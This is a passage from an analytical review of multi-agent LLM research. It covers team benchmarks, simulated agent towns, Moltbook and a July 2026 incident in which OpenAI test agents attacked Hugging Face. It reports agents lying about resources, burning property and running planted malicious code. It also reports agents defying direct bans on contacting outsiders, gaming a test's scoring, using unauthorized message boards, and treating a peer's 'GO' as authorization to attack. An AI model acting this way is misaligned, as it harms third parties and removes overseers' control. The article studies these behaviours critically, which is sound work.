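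But even in finance, most of the gain from using a team seems to come from working on the problem several times in parallel and pooling the results. Independent teams, whose members never communicated, scored 55%, about 20 points above a lone agent. Centralized teams scored 28 points above a lone agent, so coordination added about 8 points.

The budgets may also not have been equal. Kim and colleagues state that all systems used the same number of tokens, about 4,800 per trial on average. But they also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for lone agents and only 21.5 for centralized teams. The units are unclear, but overall success rates were almost equal (46.6% and 46.3%), so these figures imply that centralized teams used about three times as many tokens. If they did, the losses in PlanCraft are more striking, and the finance result is not a clean comparison at equal budgets.

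### Is there a point where teams stop helping?

Kim and colleagues' most quoted conclusion is that adding agents stops paying off once a lone agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. It comes from a statistical model fitted to all 260 results. The relevant part, with both variables on a standardized scale, is:

effect of team size = (0.040 − 0.236 × lone agent's success) × number of agents

The number of agents enters here as a logarithm. Adding agents has a positive effect when a single agent's standardized success is below 0.040 ÷ 0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

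The idea is plausible, since a team cannot improve much on an agent that already succeeds. But the crossing point could be well below or well above 45%, because the 95% interval for the first number, 0.040, runs from −0.074 to 0.155.

The estimate that represents the threshold, −0.236, was only suggestive after Kim and colleagues corrected for the number of estimates they had tested. They call the threshold their most robust finding because it survives their strictest statistical tests, but the estimate that survives is the one for the lone agent's success by itself. That estimate is positive, which means only that systems do better on tasks where a lone agent also does well.

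A more direct check used SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark fitted the 45% rule. But each combination used only 20 tasks, so luck matters. A lone agent that gets lucky on those tasks will land above the threshold, and a team is then likely to do worse simply because its luck was ordinary.

Results from other studies fit the rule loosely. The AgentRadio team gained a lot where a lone agent scored 32%, below the threshold, and the planner, executor and critic gained almost nothing at 75%, above it. But the teams studied by Pappu and colleagues still gained 8 points at 59%, also above the threshold. It seems safer to say that teams help most on tasks a lone agent usually fails than to give an exact number.

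Under this rule, teams should add less on a fixed benchmark as models get stronger. But developers can respond by giving teams harder tasks, such as famous unsolved problems in mathematics, where the success rate is near zero, far below 45%. Tests that used GPT-5 can't show how much a team adds on such problems.

Kim and colleagues also varied the size of the team, up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and decentralized teams using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier. They estimate that the total number of turns grows faster than the number of agents *n*:

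turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

This formula gives about 24 turns for three agents and 157 for ten. As a team with a fixed budget grows, each agent soon has very little left for its own reasoning. The formula fits averages over different kinds of team, and nobody tested it beyond nine agents, so it can't predict how 1,000 would behave. Mixing models did not remove the limit. In a small test, centralized teams that mixed models scored on average 12.6 points lower than teams using only the stronger model.

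### How teams go wrong

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Mert Cemri and colleagues, catalogues the failures of these systems. According to Kim and colleagues, it identifies 14 types, and those who classified the failures agreed closely (0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The types fall into three groups: faulty specifications, misalignment between agents and failures of verification.

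Kim and colleagues used these groups as the starting point for their own count of errors:

| Error | One agent | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12–19% | 17% | 12% | 9% |
| Numerical errors that build up | 21–24% | 23% | 18% | 18% |
| Leaving out earlier information | 16–25% | 24% | 11% | 8% |
| Misunderstandings or clashes between agents | None | None | 3% | 2% |

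Communication helped agents catch certain mistakes. Independent teams, which had nobody to check their work, made about as many of these mistakes as a lone agent. In hybrid teams, clashes and misunderstandings rose to 12%, probably because agents had to follow both the coordinator and their peers.

Centralized teams nevertheless succeeded no more often overall than lone agents. When the budget is fixed, the steps agents use for checking and messages leave fewer for the task, so a team can catch more errors without solving more problems.

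In the study, independent teams "amplify" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the records, the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in failed tasks. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and lone agents 53.4%, which is 1.18 times as many. The amplification estimate also had no significant effect of its own in the statistical model. The 1.18 figure is the better measure of how much less reliable independent teams are than lone agents.

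### Agents that choose their own roles

In all these teams, the researchers chose the structure. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested what happens when agents decide more for themselves. The study used eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v3.2, with 4 to 256 agents and eight protocols for coordinating them. Dochkina claims more than 25,000 task runs, although the paper's table of experiments adds up to about 20,810.

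Detailed results cover four of the eight protocols. In a first test, with eight GPT-4.1-mini agents, they scored as follows:

| Protocol | Who chooses an agent's role | What the agent knows when it starts | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent, for all the others | Its assignment | 0.640 |
| Sequential | The agent itself | The finished work of every earlier agent | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | The agent itself | The roles that others intend to take | 0.510 |
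| Shared | The agent itself | The roles that agents took in past tasks | 0.503 |

Sequential also beat Coordinator with 16 agents and stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.875 with Sequential and 0.767 with Coordinator, and the gaps were similar for DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

In the protocol that did best, agents take turns in a fixed order. Each agent reads everything done so far, picks a role, and either contributes or passes. This is only partly self-organization, because the agents choose their own roles but the harness sets the order of turns and what each agent sees. The two protocols that gave agents the most autonomy did worst.

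Dochkina attributes Sequential's success to combining a fixed order with free choice of roles. But agents also chose their own roles under Broadcast and Shared, so free choice alone can't explain it. Sequential is the only one of the four in which agents see finished work, which seems a more likely reason for its lead. Running Sequential with assigned roles would separate the two explanations.

Another experiment compared free and fixed roles more directly, with eight agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher with free roles than with fixed ones (0.594 against 0.574), and GLM-5 scored lower (0.519 against 0.574). Dochkina concludes that only strong models benefit from organizing themselves. This is still a hypothesis to test, because the experiment compared only one strong model with one weaker one, and the strong model gained only 0.02.

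The quality scores also need caution because no human checked them. An LLM judge rated each answer from 1 to 4 on each of four criteria: accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness. Quality is the total divided by 16, so the minimum is 0.25, and Claude's scores of 0.875 and 0.767 correspond to 14.0 and 12.3 points. The tasks were synthetic, and the hardest had no single correct answer. Dochkina acknowledges that an LLM judge may prefer longer answers, which 16 agents adding to one another's work in sequence could well produce. The paper describes the judge as always separate from the model it judges, but GPT-4o filled both roles in the first series of experiments.

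The greatest gap is that Dochkina reports no result for a single agent; the smallest group has four. Because the last agent in the queue has read everything, the natural comparison is one agent that revises its own answer 16 times. Without that comparison, the study can show that one way of running a team is better than another, but not that a team is better than a single agent.

The results for very large groups add little to the case for teams. On the easiest tasks, which involve one subject and three to five steps, quality was 0.964 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256. Adding 192 agents kept quality steady, as Dochkina says, but did not measurably improve it, and by the paper's estimate it multiplied the cost by 4.6. About 45% of the 256 agents did not take part, which was reasonable for such simple tasks.

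The paper also reports that eight agents invented 5,006 different roles over many tasks. The roles are names the agents gave themselves, and a model that calls itself a "migration risk analyst" in one task and a "transition risk specialist" in the next has not acquired a new skill. To show that the roles matter, Dochkina would need to shuffle them and see whether the work gets worse.

### Counting the extra tokens

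Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 account of its multi-agent research system, which reported that agents consume 15 times more tokens. They don't specify the baseline, which matters because a team with 15 times the tokens of a lone agent could do much better without any teamwork. For example, an agent that solves a problem on 10% of its attempts has a 79% chance of solving it at least once in 15 independent attempts.

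An example with invented numbers shows how the choice of comparison can decide the result. Suppose there are 100 tasks. One run of a single agent costs $1 per task and solves 40 of them on average. A team costs $5 per task and solves 60. The fair comparison is with five runs of the single agent, and their result depends on how the 40 successes arise:

| Invented tasks | Single agent's chance in one run | Expected successes in one run | Solved at least once in five runs | Solved in at least three of five runs |
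|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 easy tasks | 80% | 24 | 30.0 | 28.3 |
| 40 medium tasks | 40% | 16 | 36.9 | 12.7 |
| 30 impossible tasks | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 40 | about 67 | about 41 |

Whether the team beats a single agent with the same budget depends on whether answers can be checked reliably. If a program can check them, the user keeps any run that succeeded, and the single agent solves 67 tasks to the team's 60. If nobody can check them and the user accepts an answer only when most runs agree on it, the single agent solves 41, well below the team's 60. If some of the team's 60 were among the tasks that are impossible for the single agent, the team would be doing something that no number of separate runs could achieve.

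Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, want researchers to report such comparisons as a standard measure. Qian, who led the work on MacNet, is one of them. They complain that the field relies on trial and error, because the usual scores can't distinguish collaboration from a larger budget. They propose a number called collaboration gain, written Γ:

Γ = team's performance / best performance of a single agent with the same budget

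A Γ above 1 indicates that collaboration helped. In the invented example, Γ is 60 ÷ 67 = 0.90 with a reliable check and 60 ÷ 41 = 1.46 without one. Comparing the team with a single run would give 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5, but that ratio does not measure the gain from collaboration.

Most published results don't include Γ, but some contain enough information to estimate it:

| Study and task | Team | Comparison | Γ |
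|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, finance, centralized team | 63.1% | 34.9% (one agent) | 1.81 |
| AgentRadio, long tasks | 62.1% | 37.9% (best of six runs) | 1.64 |
| Pappu and colleagues, mathematics and physics | 66.7% | 58.7% (strongest member with the team's computation) | 1.14 |
| Choi and colleagues, short questions, two rounds of debate with Qwen | 73.8% | 76.9% (vote only, with fewer answers) | 0.96 |
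| Kim and colleagues, PlanCraft, hybrid team | 34.6% | 56.8% (one agent) | 0.61 |

The finance figure is the least reliable of the high figures because it is unclear how many tokens those teams used. The AgentRadio result is stronger evidence because its costs are known.

Γ is a ratio, so it makes a rise from 10% to 20% look far more impressive than one from 80% to 95%, though the second removes three quarters of the failures. It also depends on where the scoring scale starts. In Dochkina's study, Sequential's lead over Coordinator is 14% on the published scale, which starts at 0.25, but would be 21% on a scale starting at zero. Fan and colleagues let researchers choose the performance score and type of budget for each task, so different researchers could get different values for the same system.

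The denominator is even harder to measure, because nobody can be sure they have found a single agent's best performance. Researchers who have spent months improving a team also have little reason to spend as long improving the single agent they compare it with, so a published Γ is more likely to be too high than too low.

Γ also does not measure self-organization. The finance teams with the highest Γ worked under a structure that researchers had fixed in advance, and Γ cannot be calculated for the study that gave agents the most freedom to choose their roles, because it has no single-agent result.

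## Observations of simulated towns and public networks of agents

Agents in simulated towns and on public networks are not assigned tasks and largely decide how to spend their time. Researchers can watch a phrase, a rumor or a joint project spread among them for days or weeks. But these studies usually have no comparison group, such as the same agents kept apart, so it is hard to tell what effect the agents' interaction had.

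### The Valentine's Day party

In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built the best-known simulated town, which they described in *Generative Agents*. Its 25 agents ran on GPT-3.5. Each kept a record of what it saw and heard, drew general conclusions from that record (a step the researchers called reflection), and planned its day.

The researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party at her café but did not script the invitations. Isabella invited other agents, the news spread, and 12 had heard about the party by the end of the simulation. Five of them came. Of the other seven, three said they had other commitments, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

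People supplied the idea, the date and the place, and the agents carried out the rest. *Agentic Large Language Models* therefore calls the interactions semi-autonomous and concludes that social patterns can emerge "with the right starting prompt".

To test what each part of the design contributed, Park and colleagues also interviewed the agents and had 100 people rank the answers by believability. Agents with memory, reflection and planning ranked highest. Removing reflection made the answers less believable, and removing planning as well lowered their ranking further. Agents with none of the three ranked below people hired to write answers in character. The experiment was controlled, but it only tested single agents in interviews. The researchers didn't rerun the town without memory or planning, so nobody knows whether the party would still have taken place.

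### Five towns with the same rules

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at Emergence AI, a startup in New York, ran towns of ten agents for 15 days each. The towns had more than 40 locations, and the agents had more than 120 tools for talking, moving, voting, writing and searching the news. Agents lost energy over time and died if it ran out. They could change the town's rules or remove one another if 70% of those voting agreed.

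The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the designers also gave agents a tool for each. Agents that committed these crimes therefore chose them from a list rather than inventing them.

Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth mixed all four models. Everything else was the same at the start:

| Town | Agents alive after 15 days | Punches, thefts and arson | New articles in the constitution |
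|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose steadily throughout | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | Rose quickly until the agents died | 0 |

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say the general outcome was consistent, though the figures varied. They report one "representative" run of each town and don't say how many runs they did. They also used cheaper models, not each company's best, and decline to rank them. The headline of Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, nevertheless called Claude the safest and reported that Grok had committed 180 crimes.

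The Claude town looks less impressive in other respects. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favor, which suggests little real debate. It also had the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases in which an agent lied about its resources. Typically, the agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent some, when the town's accounts showed that it had credits.

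Akkil and colleagues found these cases by having a language model search the logs, then checking what it flagged against the accounts and other records. Only 12 of 28 flags in the mixed town and 5 of 16 in the Gemini town were confirmed. Some rejected flags were for agents that had truthfully reported a theft or a fire. Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes, but the records show only two completed deals across all five towns, so judging the towns by their conversations alone would greatly overstate the corruption.

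### Does the company an agent keep change its behavior?

The mixed town comes closest to testing the effect of interaction, because it placed the same models under the same rules with different neighbors. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. For Gemini agents, the share fell from 5.3% to 4.2%. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it.

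That may be true, but the evidence comes from few agents. One of the mixed town's three Gemini agents committed 114 punches, thefts and fires combined, another committed 102, and the third committed 3. If agents running on the same model differ this much, three Grok agents are too few to establish that Grok behaves better in a mixed town. One agent committed all three Claude crimes. The Grok rates also come from different circumstances, since the agents in the all-Grok town lived for only a few days and may have been fighting over their remaining energy. Comparing the first four days of both towns would be fairer.

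The paper itself describes its general observations as illustrations, not causal claims, though its list of findings reads more strongly than that.

### What the towns produced

These towns had no set task, so no score can show whether ten agents achieved more than one would have. A few results give indirect evidence. Agents could write new tools and vote to add them to the town's collection, which could make the group more capable over time. Across all five towns, they added two tools and used them nine times in total.

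In the mixed town, the survivors voted to create a new agent called Lux. They approved a protocol for welcoming it and published a letter explaining how its arrival would change everything, but Lux never appeared.

Akkil and colleagues attach more significance to two Claude agents in the same town. One of them published a statistical study of 2,110 logged actions, which included predictions to check later and cited four earlier papers written in the town, one of them by the other Claude agent. Akkil and colleagues call this a "self-organized two-agent research program". Nobody had told the agents to do it, and it continued while other agents were setting fires. Akkil and colleagues did not adopt the study's numerical claims, so this is evidence that the agents wrote and cited papers, but not that they discovered anything. LLMs are trained on a great many scientific papers and would be able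 to imitate one.

### Staged attacks and a false memorandum

The company began a larger experiment, Emergence World 2, on June 29, 2026, and released the results in September. Seven towns each ran on a different model: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max or Mistral Medium 3.5. An eighth used a mix of them. According to Inc. Russia, most towns ran for 16 days and the mixed one for 21, with more than 850,000 calls to the models. The Grok town died out on the fourth day, as its predecessor had.

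This time the researchers also attacked the towns. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) gives the fullest account.

The attacks began on the fourth day with messages that promised free credits and linked to a page of harmful code. Agents in all seven surviving towns recognized the threat and warned the others, but some of them still used the material. In the Gemini town, one agent ran the code to raise its own bank balance. Three days later it burned down the bank, reasoning that a fault in the system would then create new money. Three agents in the Mistral town saved the attackers' code in their long-term notes as valuable technical documentation.

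On the tenth day, every agent received a forged town hall memo saying that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down advanced AI, including their town. Agents in every town reacted without first checking the claim. Those in the Gemini town passed a constitutional amendment within 78 minutes and added five more over the following days. They also agreed to move together at 8 p.m. to a parallel world that did not exist.

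An agent in the DeepSeek town posted a correction to the false shutdown claim after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but agents there still referred to the shutdown as a real threat more than 500 times over the next five days. The agent that had posted the correction made 56 of those references. Models of shared records predict that false entries will spread, but in this town the false entry persisted even after a true one was added alongside it.

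The last attack, on the thirteenth day, tested the agents' restraint. A search tool appeared that could read other agents' private diaries, and agents were told openly that it came from a break-in. Nine agents in the Gemini town ran 185 searches, 140 of them by one agent. Agents in the GPT town ran 11 searches, all to find out what had leaked about themselves.

### The Claude agents that contacted outsiders

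The strongest sign of self-organization arose outside any staged attack. Inc. Russia reports that agents in the Claude town studied their own economy and concluded that they needed contact with people outside the simulation. They divided up the work, set up public channels and received replies from four real people. To stop this, the researchers imposed four rounds of restrictions, including a direct ban in the agents' instructions, but the agents kept their shared goal.

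When the researchers cut off contact, the agents decided further work was pointless and took a collective "vow of silence". Messages between them fell by about 81%, although they had instructions to keep working.

If the account is accurate, these agents chose a goal, divided the work and kept at it against the wishes of the people running the town. That is much more than agreeing on a letter in the naming game, but it doesn't show that the group was necessary. One Claude agent with the same internet access and two weeks to work might have reached the same conclusion and written to the same people.

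### A private vocabulary

Every town also developed its own expressions. Qubit reports that in each case one agent began using a phrase and the others adopted it within days. In the Mistral town, "the ledger remembers who" meant that nobody escapes responsibility for their actions, and it occurred 4,927 times. In the GPT town, "clean null" meant someone had looked for something and established that it wasn't there.

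Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) was one of several alarming headlines. These particular phrases are ordinary jargon, and Qubit explains each in a line. Other messages may have been stranger, since Gazzetta.gr's *Πράκτορες ΑΙ δημιούργησαν τη δική τους ακατάληπτη γλώσσα σε ψηφιακό κόσμο* reports that at least 40% of messages in the Gemini, GPT and Claude towns were incomprehensible. That figure depends heavily on who read the messages and how much of the earlier conversation they had seen.

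Logs are well suited to this kind of question because they record the order in which agents used a phrase. But ten copies of Mistral's model may all tend to use the phrase, and one agent may just have used it first. A second Mistral town would help to settle this. If its agents also began to talk about the ledger, the phrase would owe more to the model than to the first agent's influence.

### One run per town

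Inc. Russia reports that the company ran each town, including the Mistral one, only once, and warns that the results can't be used to estimate how often any of these behaviors would occur. They can't support a comparison of models either. Suppose towns running on a certain model die out half the time. In a pair of such towns, there is a 50% chance that one dies out and the other survives (2 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the two towns were labeled with different model names, that outcome would look like a difference between models.

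In both studies, a Grok town collapsed in about four days, with different versions of the model. Inc. Russia also reports that some agents committed dozens or hundreds of harmful acts a day among their own kind but almost stopped in the mixed town. This makes it more credible that neighbors affect an agent's behavior, although the same company designed both towns.

Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the results. It concludes that the software around an agent should make harmful actions impossible, regardless of the agent's own judgment, and Qubit points out that the company sells business services built on this principle. Qubit adds that the data are public, so others can check them. Barkley (2026) is similarly cautious in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, writing that the results "purport to show" how agents respond to unexpected events.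 The company's advice still seems sensible, given how the agents responded to the harmful code.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a public website where AI agents post, comment and vote much as people do on Reddit, launched in late January 2026. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports that some observers called it a possible "liftoff" moment for AI agents. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) gives the site's own count of more than 1.5 million agents by February 2, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) later put the number at over two million. Meta bought the site in March.

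The number of sign-ups is a poor measure of activity. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) used a dataset of 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the first twelve days. If the dataset is complete, fewer than one in five of the 1.5 million registered agents could have written a post in that time.

### Who wrote the posts?

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes Moltbook as having "no human users in the interaction loop". Moltbook was meant to work this way, but its security was too weak to guarantee it. In February the security company Wiz found an exposed database containing the keys agents used to log in, which it described in *Hacking Moltbook: The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control*. Wiz also found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of nearly 90 each.

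Lewis examined three agents in detail and argues that the timestamps on their posts, accurate to a fraction of a second, show machine patterns that "rule out human puppeteering". This is reasonable evidence that software published those posts. But three chosen agents can't show how much of the site was automated, and timestamps can't show what an owner told an agent to write about.

Owners could do that easily, because most agents in Lewis's data ran on OpenClaw, a free program that stores an agent's character in a text file on its owner's machine and loads it every time the agent starts up. An owner who writes "you are fascinated by your own existence" in that file will get philosophical posts at perfectly regular intervals. Anyone who claims that a topic arose spontaneously among agents needs to rule out such instructions, but Lewis doesn't, because she is studying whether agents can describe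 and act on their own condition, whatever first prompted them to.

### Were the agents responding to one another?

Studies of the network give different impressions. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* leaves open whether the site was largely a "thin simulacrum" of human behavior, without sustained exchange, or whether agents are social in ways that look quite unlike human conversation.

*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) compared the pattern of interactions among agents with randomized versions and with human networks. It found that the pattern was not random, and that the number of interactions grew with the size of the network at about the same rate as in human networks. Agents formed tight clusters, and the best-connected agents interacted mostly with poorly connected ones, a combination that is unusual in human networks.

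These findings are compatible because a network can have a clear structure even if few agents hold conversations. For instance, thousands of agents might each leave one comment under the same few popular posts. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which attention was distributed far more unequally than in human social systems, with the top 10% of posts receiving 96.64% of all upvotes.

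Ting et al. (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, question whether agents should be compared with people at all, because agents have different motives and ways of communicating. They set out to collect 10,000 posts through the site's official interface and studied the posts' wording and emotional tone as well as the network. Their objection has some force for the network measures, because an agent that runs on a schedule, reads what is at the top of the page and leaves a comment will produce statistics that are odd by human standards. The schedule explains those statistics just as well as a social preference would.

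None of these network measures shows that agents influence one another. A reply shows that one agent's post reached another, but not that the post changed what the second agent did afterward. Repetition doesn't show influence either, because agents with the same model and similar instruction files may write the same thing without having read each other's posts. An owner could test for influence by running two copies of an agent for a month, one with access to Moltbook and one without, and comparing what they write and do.

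### Agents that talked until the money ran out

The journalist Evan Ratliff started a company in 2025 and staffed it with AI agents, an experiment he described in his podcast *Shell Game* and in WIRED. When the agents chatted about their invented weekends, he joked that it sounded like a company retreat. The agents then began planning one, and discussed dates and places without him until they had used up the credit he had paid for.

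No agent obviously malfunctioned. Each message prompted a plausible reply, and nothing in the software ended the exchange. Ratliff later got better results by using a program to limit how many times each agent could speak in a meeting.

The retreat had many messages, full participation and a shared goal, so it would look like a success by some common measures. Such measures would also be misleading for the mixed town in Emergence World, which published 360 posts, more than any other town, even though seven of its ten agents died.

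### What a comparison would add

In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) are enthusiastic about agent societies and write that groups of LLMs show "emergent dynamics absent from isolated models". But they also say that researchers must be able to tell an emergent result from an artifact. An emergent result should survive changes to incidental details of the setup. In the simulated towns, researchers could test this by renaming the locations, rewording the rules or removing the arson tool, and then checking which differences between models remain.

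Researchers could test whether interaction causes a behavior by running the same town with messages blocked or delivered to agents in a different town. If the crime rate stayed the same, interaction would not be the cause. Survival could serve as a test of collective ability, since agents need energy to stay alive. All ten Claude agents survived the first study while passing 32 new articles, but this does not show that their government helped them survive, because ten Claude agents each living alone with the same tools might have done just as well.

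A single uncontrolled run can be enough to challenge an assumption about how agents behave. Someone who believes that agents will obey a direct ban on contacting outsiders has to reconsider after one simulated town in which they didn't. The same applies to the unapproved message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026. Deciding what to do about such behavior depends partly on how often it happens and whether a lone agent would have done it too.

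## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a case of unplanned coordination

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left the bounds of their test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but hundreds worked together. Their messages and much of their reasoning survive, so researchers can trace in more detail how the group formed than they could on Moltbook, where they mostly saw only the posts.

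*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and used the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' chains of thought (the text a model writes for itself before it acts). OpenAI's technical report gives more detail on how it trained the models.

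### How the group grew

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. From July 7, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on it, each with its own task. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Late on July 8, one agent concluded that its task had no solution of the kind the test required. It had noticed that other agents were using the same software service, so it left a message there asking for ideas. Others replied and posted their own messages. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

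After the first 53 agents posted on the message board, only 23 more did so in the next three hours. Many later members arrived because OpenAI launched new batches of agents on July 10 and 11, so the board did not grow only by spreading from agent to agent. Even 1,200 agents were at most 6% of the total if OpenAI started 20,000 or more. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part if they had harder tasks or more room to reason.

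Other agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents used it far less. The researchers don't explain why. Agents probably get more replies on a busier board, so a small early lead could grow, as it does for a name in the naming game.

The investigators sorted the messages on the main board automatically, by their wording:

| Type of message, July 7–13 | Number |
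|---|---|
| Sharing information or ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Coordination | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

Coordination makes up only about 5% of this total, although some of the requests also handed out work. Agents mostly used the board as a shared notebook that they read and added to, much like the traces termites leave for one another. But they addressed nearly 25,000 messages to individual agents, so they also used the board for conversation.

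The chains of thought sometimes show one agent influencing another, which the Moltbook studies could not establish. On July 9, an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent found the main page too crowded and apparently came up with the same idea independently. The next day, a third agent looked at one of these mailboxes, wrote in its reasoning that it would follow the new convention, and made its own, which received 124 entries.

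### Coordinators and rules

About ten hours after the board began, an agent joined with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger compute budget. The founder gave its notes file to this agent, which became the main coordinator. It handed out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that took them on often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received an assignment that traced back to this coordinator.

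Because the sample is so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. The share also counts assignments that agents received, whether or not they carried them out. Since other agents sent the remaining 90% of assignments, the group resembled a network with a few busy hubs more than a hierarchy under one leader.

The hubs also changed, and different agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face. Members specialized in parts of the attack that they called "lanes". Early on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. All the attack's known coordinators were among them, and activity fell sharply. The group lost many ordinary members at the same time, so the drop doesn't show how much it depended on its coordinators.

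Most agents didn't need an order to join the attack. The investigators had an AI model classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and allowed several reasons for each agent:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about how the test was scored, or access to the scoring | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| An assignment or a division of labor | 25 |
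| Helping other agents | 21 |

Some agents also joined in because others had. One wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at this stage quickly joined in. The investigators found only one agent that refused entirely, after it identified the activity as malicious.

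The agents also developed rules for shared work. "HOLD" meant others should leave something alone, "VETO" blocked a proposed action, and an "owner" was responsible for a file or project. Once, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to upload it because only the owner was supposed to replace the file. It announced a countdown, received no veto and uploaded the copy. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate and left the file alone.

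The same rules failed on other occasions. One agent proposed a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, too little time for anyone to respond. Another found that someone had changed its files despite its "HOLD". The main coordinator wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts".

A veto could also restrain the group. One agent considered emailing a real person to ask for access to data, and asked the board for consent. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access, and the first agent complied. The veto blocked this method but did not stop the attack, and the agent that cast it had made two of the attack's main breakthroughs.

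On July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically so others could check who sent them. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check their signatures, and the investigators counted 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Was the group self-organized?

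No outsider appointed the coordinators or decided who would act when, as Dochkina's harness did. In this respect, the group organized itself more fully than the teams in most experiments. But people had supplied many of the conditions:

| | What the agents did | What people had supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting place | Turned a software service into a message board | A service that all the agents could reach |
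| Goal | Chose joint projects | A test that every agent was trying to pass |
| Leadership | Took and gave assignments | Budgets of different sizes, with a large one for the main coordinator |
| Rules | Introduced holds, vetoes and signatures | Training text that describes how people use such rules |
| Cooperation | Helped agents with other tasks | Training in which models worked together |

The test gave agents a strong reason to seek help. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so each of these tasks was about 47 times as likely to come up as any of the others. Agents with impossible tasks all needed another way to pass, and a method that worked for one could work for the rest. This made cooperation much easier, because they all wanted the same thing and none of them lost out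 if another got it.

The agents' training is an even better reason to doubt that the cooperation was spontaneous. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. According to OpenAI's own report, in rare cases some models learned to communicate through improvised channels when their official messaging tool was off, and training reinforced the habit. During one training run for the main model in the incident, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

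OpenAI traces the habit back to May. An agent in training needed a file it could not get and left a note asking other agents to upload it. By the next day, others had begun to find such notes, which gradually became a message board. OpenAI erased the board's messages in early July, but agents built two new boards within about a day of the test's restart. The July board is therefore unlikely to have been a fluke. But the boards are not independent repetitions, because the main model had been in training while the earlier board existed and may have learned to look for one.

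Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions. That may also explain the coordinators' success, since an agent could then direct others simply by posting orders. In *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, an essay written with AI assistance, Rao highlights a case from OpenAI's report in which an agent recognized that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorized, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO", which it took as authorization.

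The coordination can therefore fairly be called "unplanned", and also "self-organized" if that refers to the group's structure. But the members' readiness to cooperate came at least partly from their training. Without that training, the same agents on the same service might have communicated much less, though nobody has tested this.

### Did the group achieve more than one agent could?

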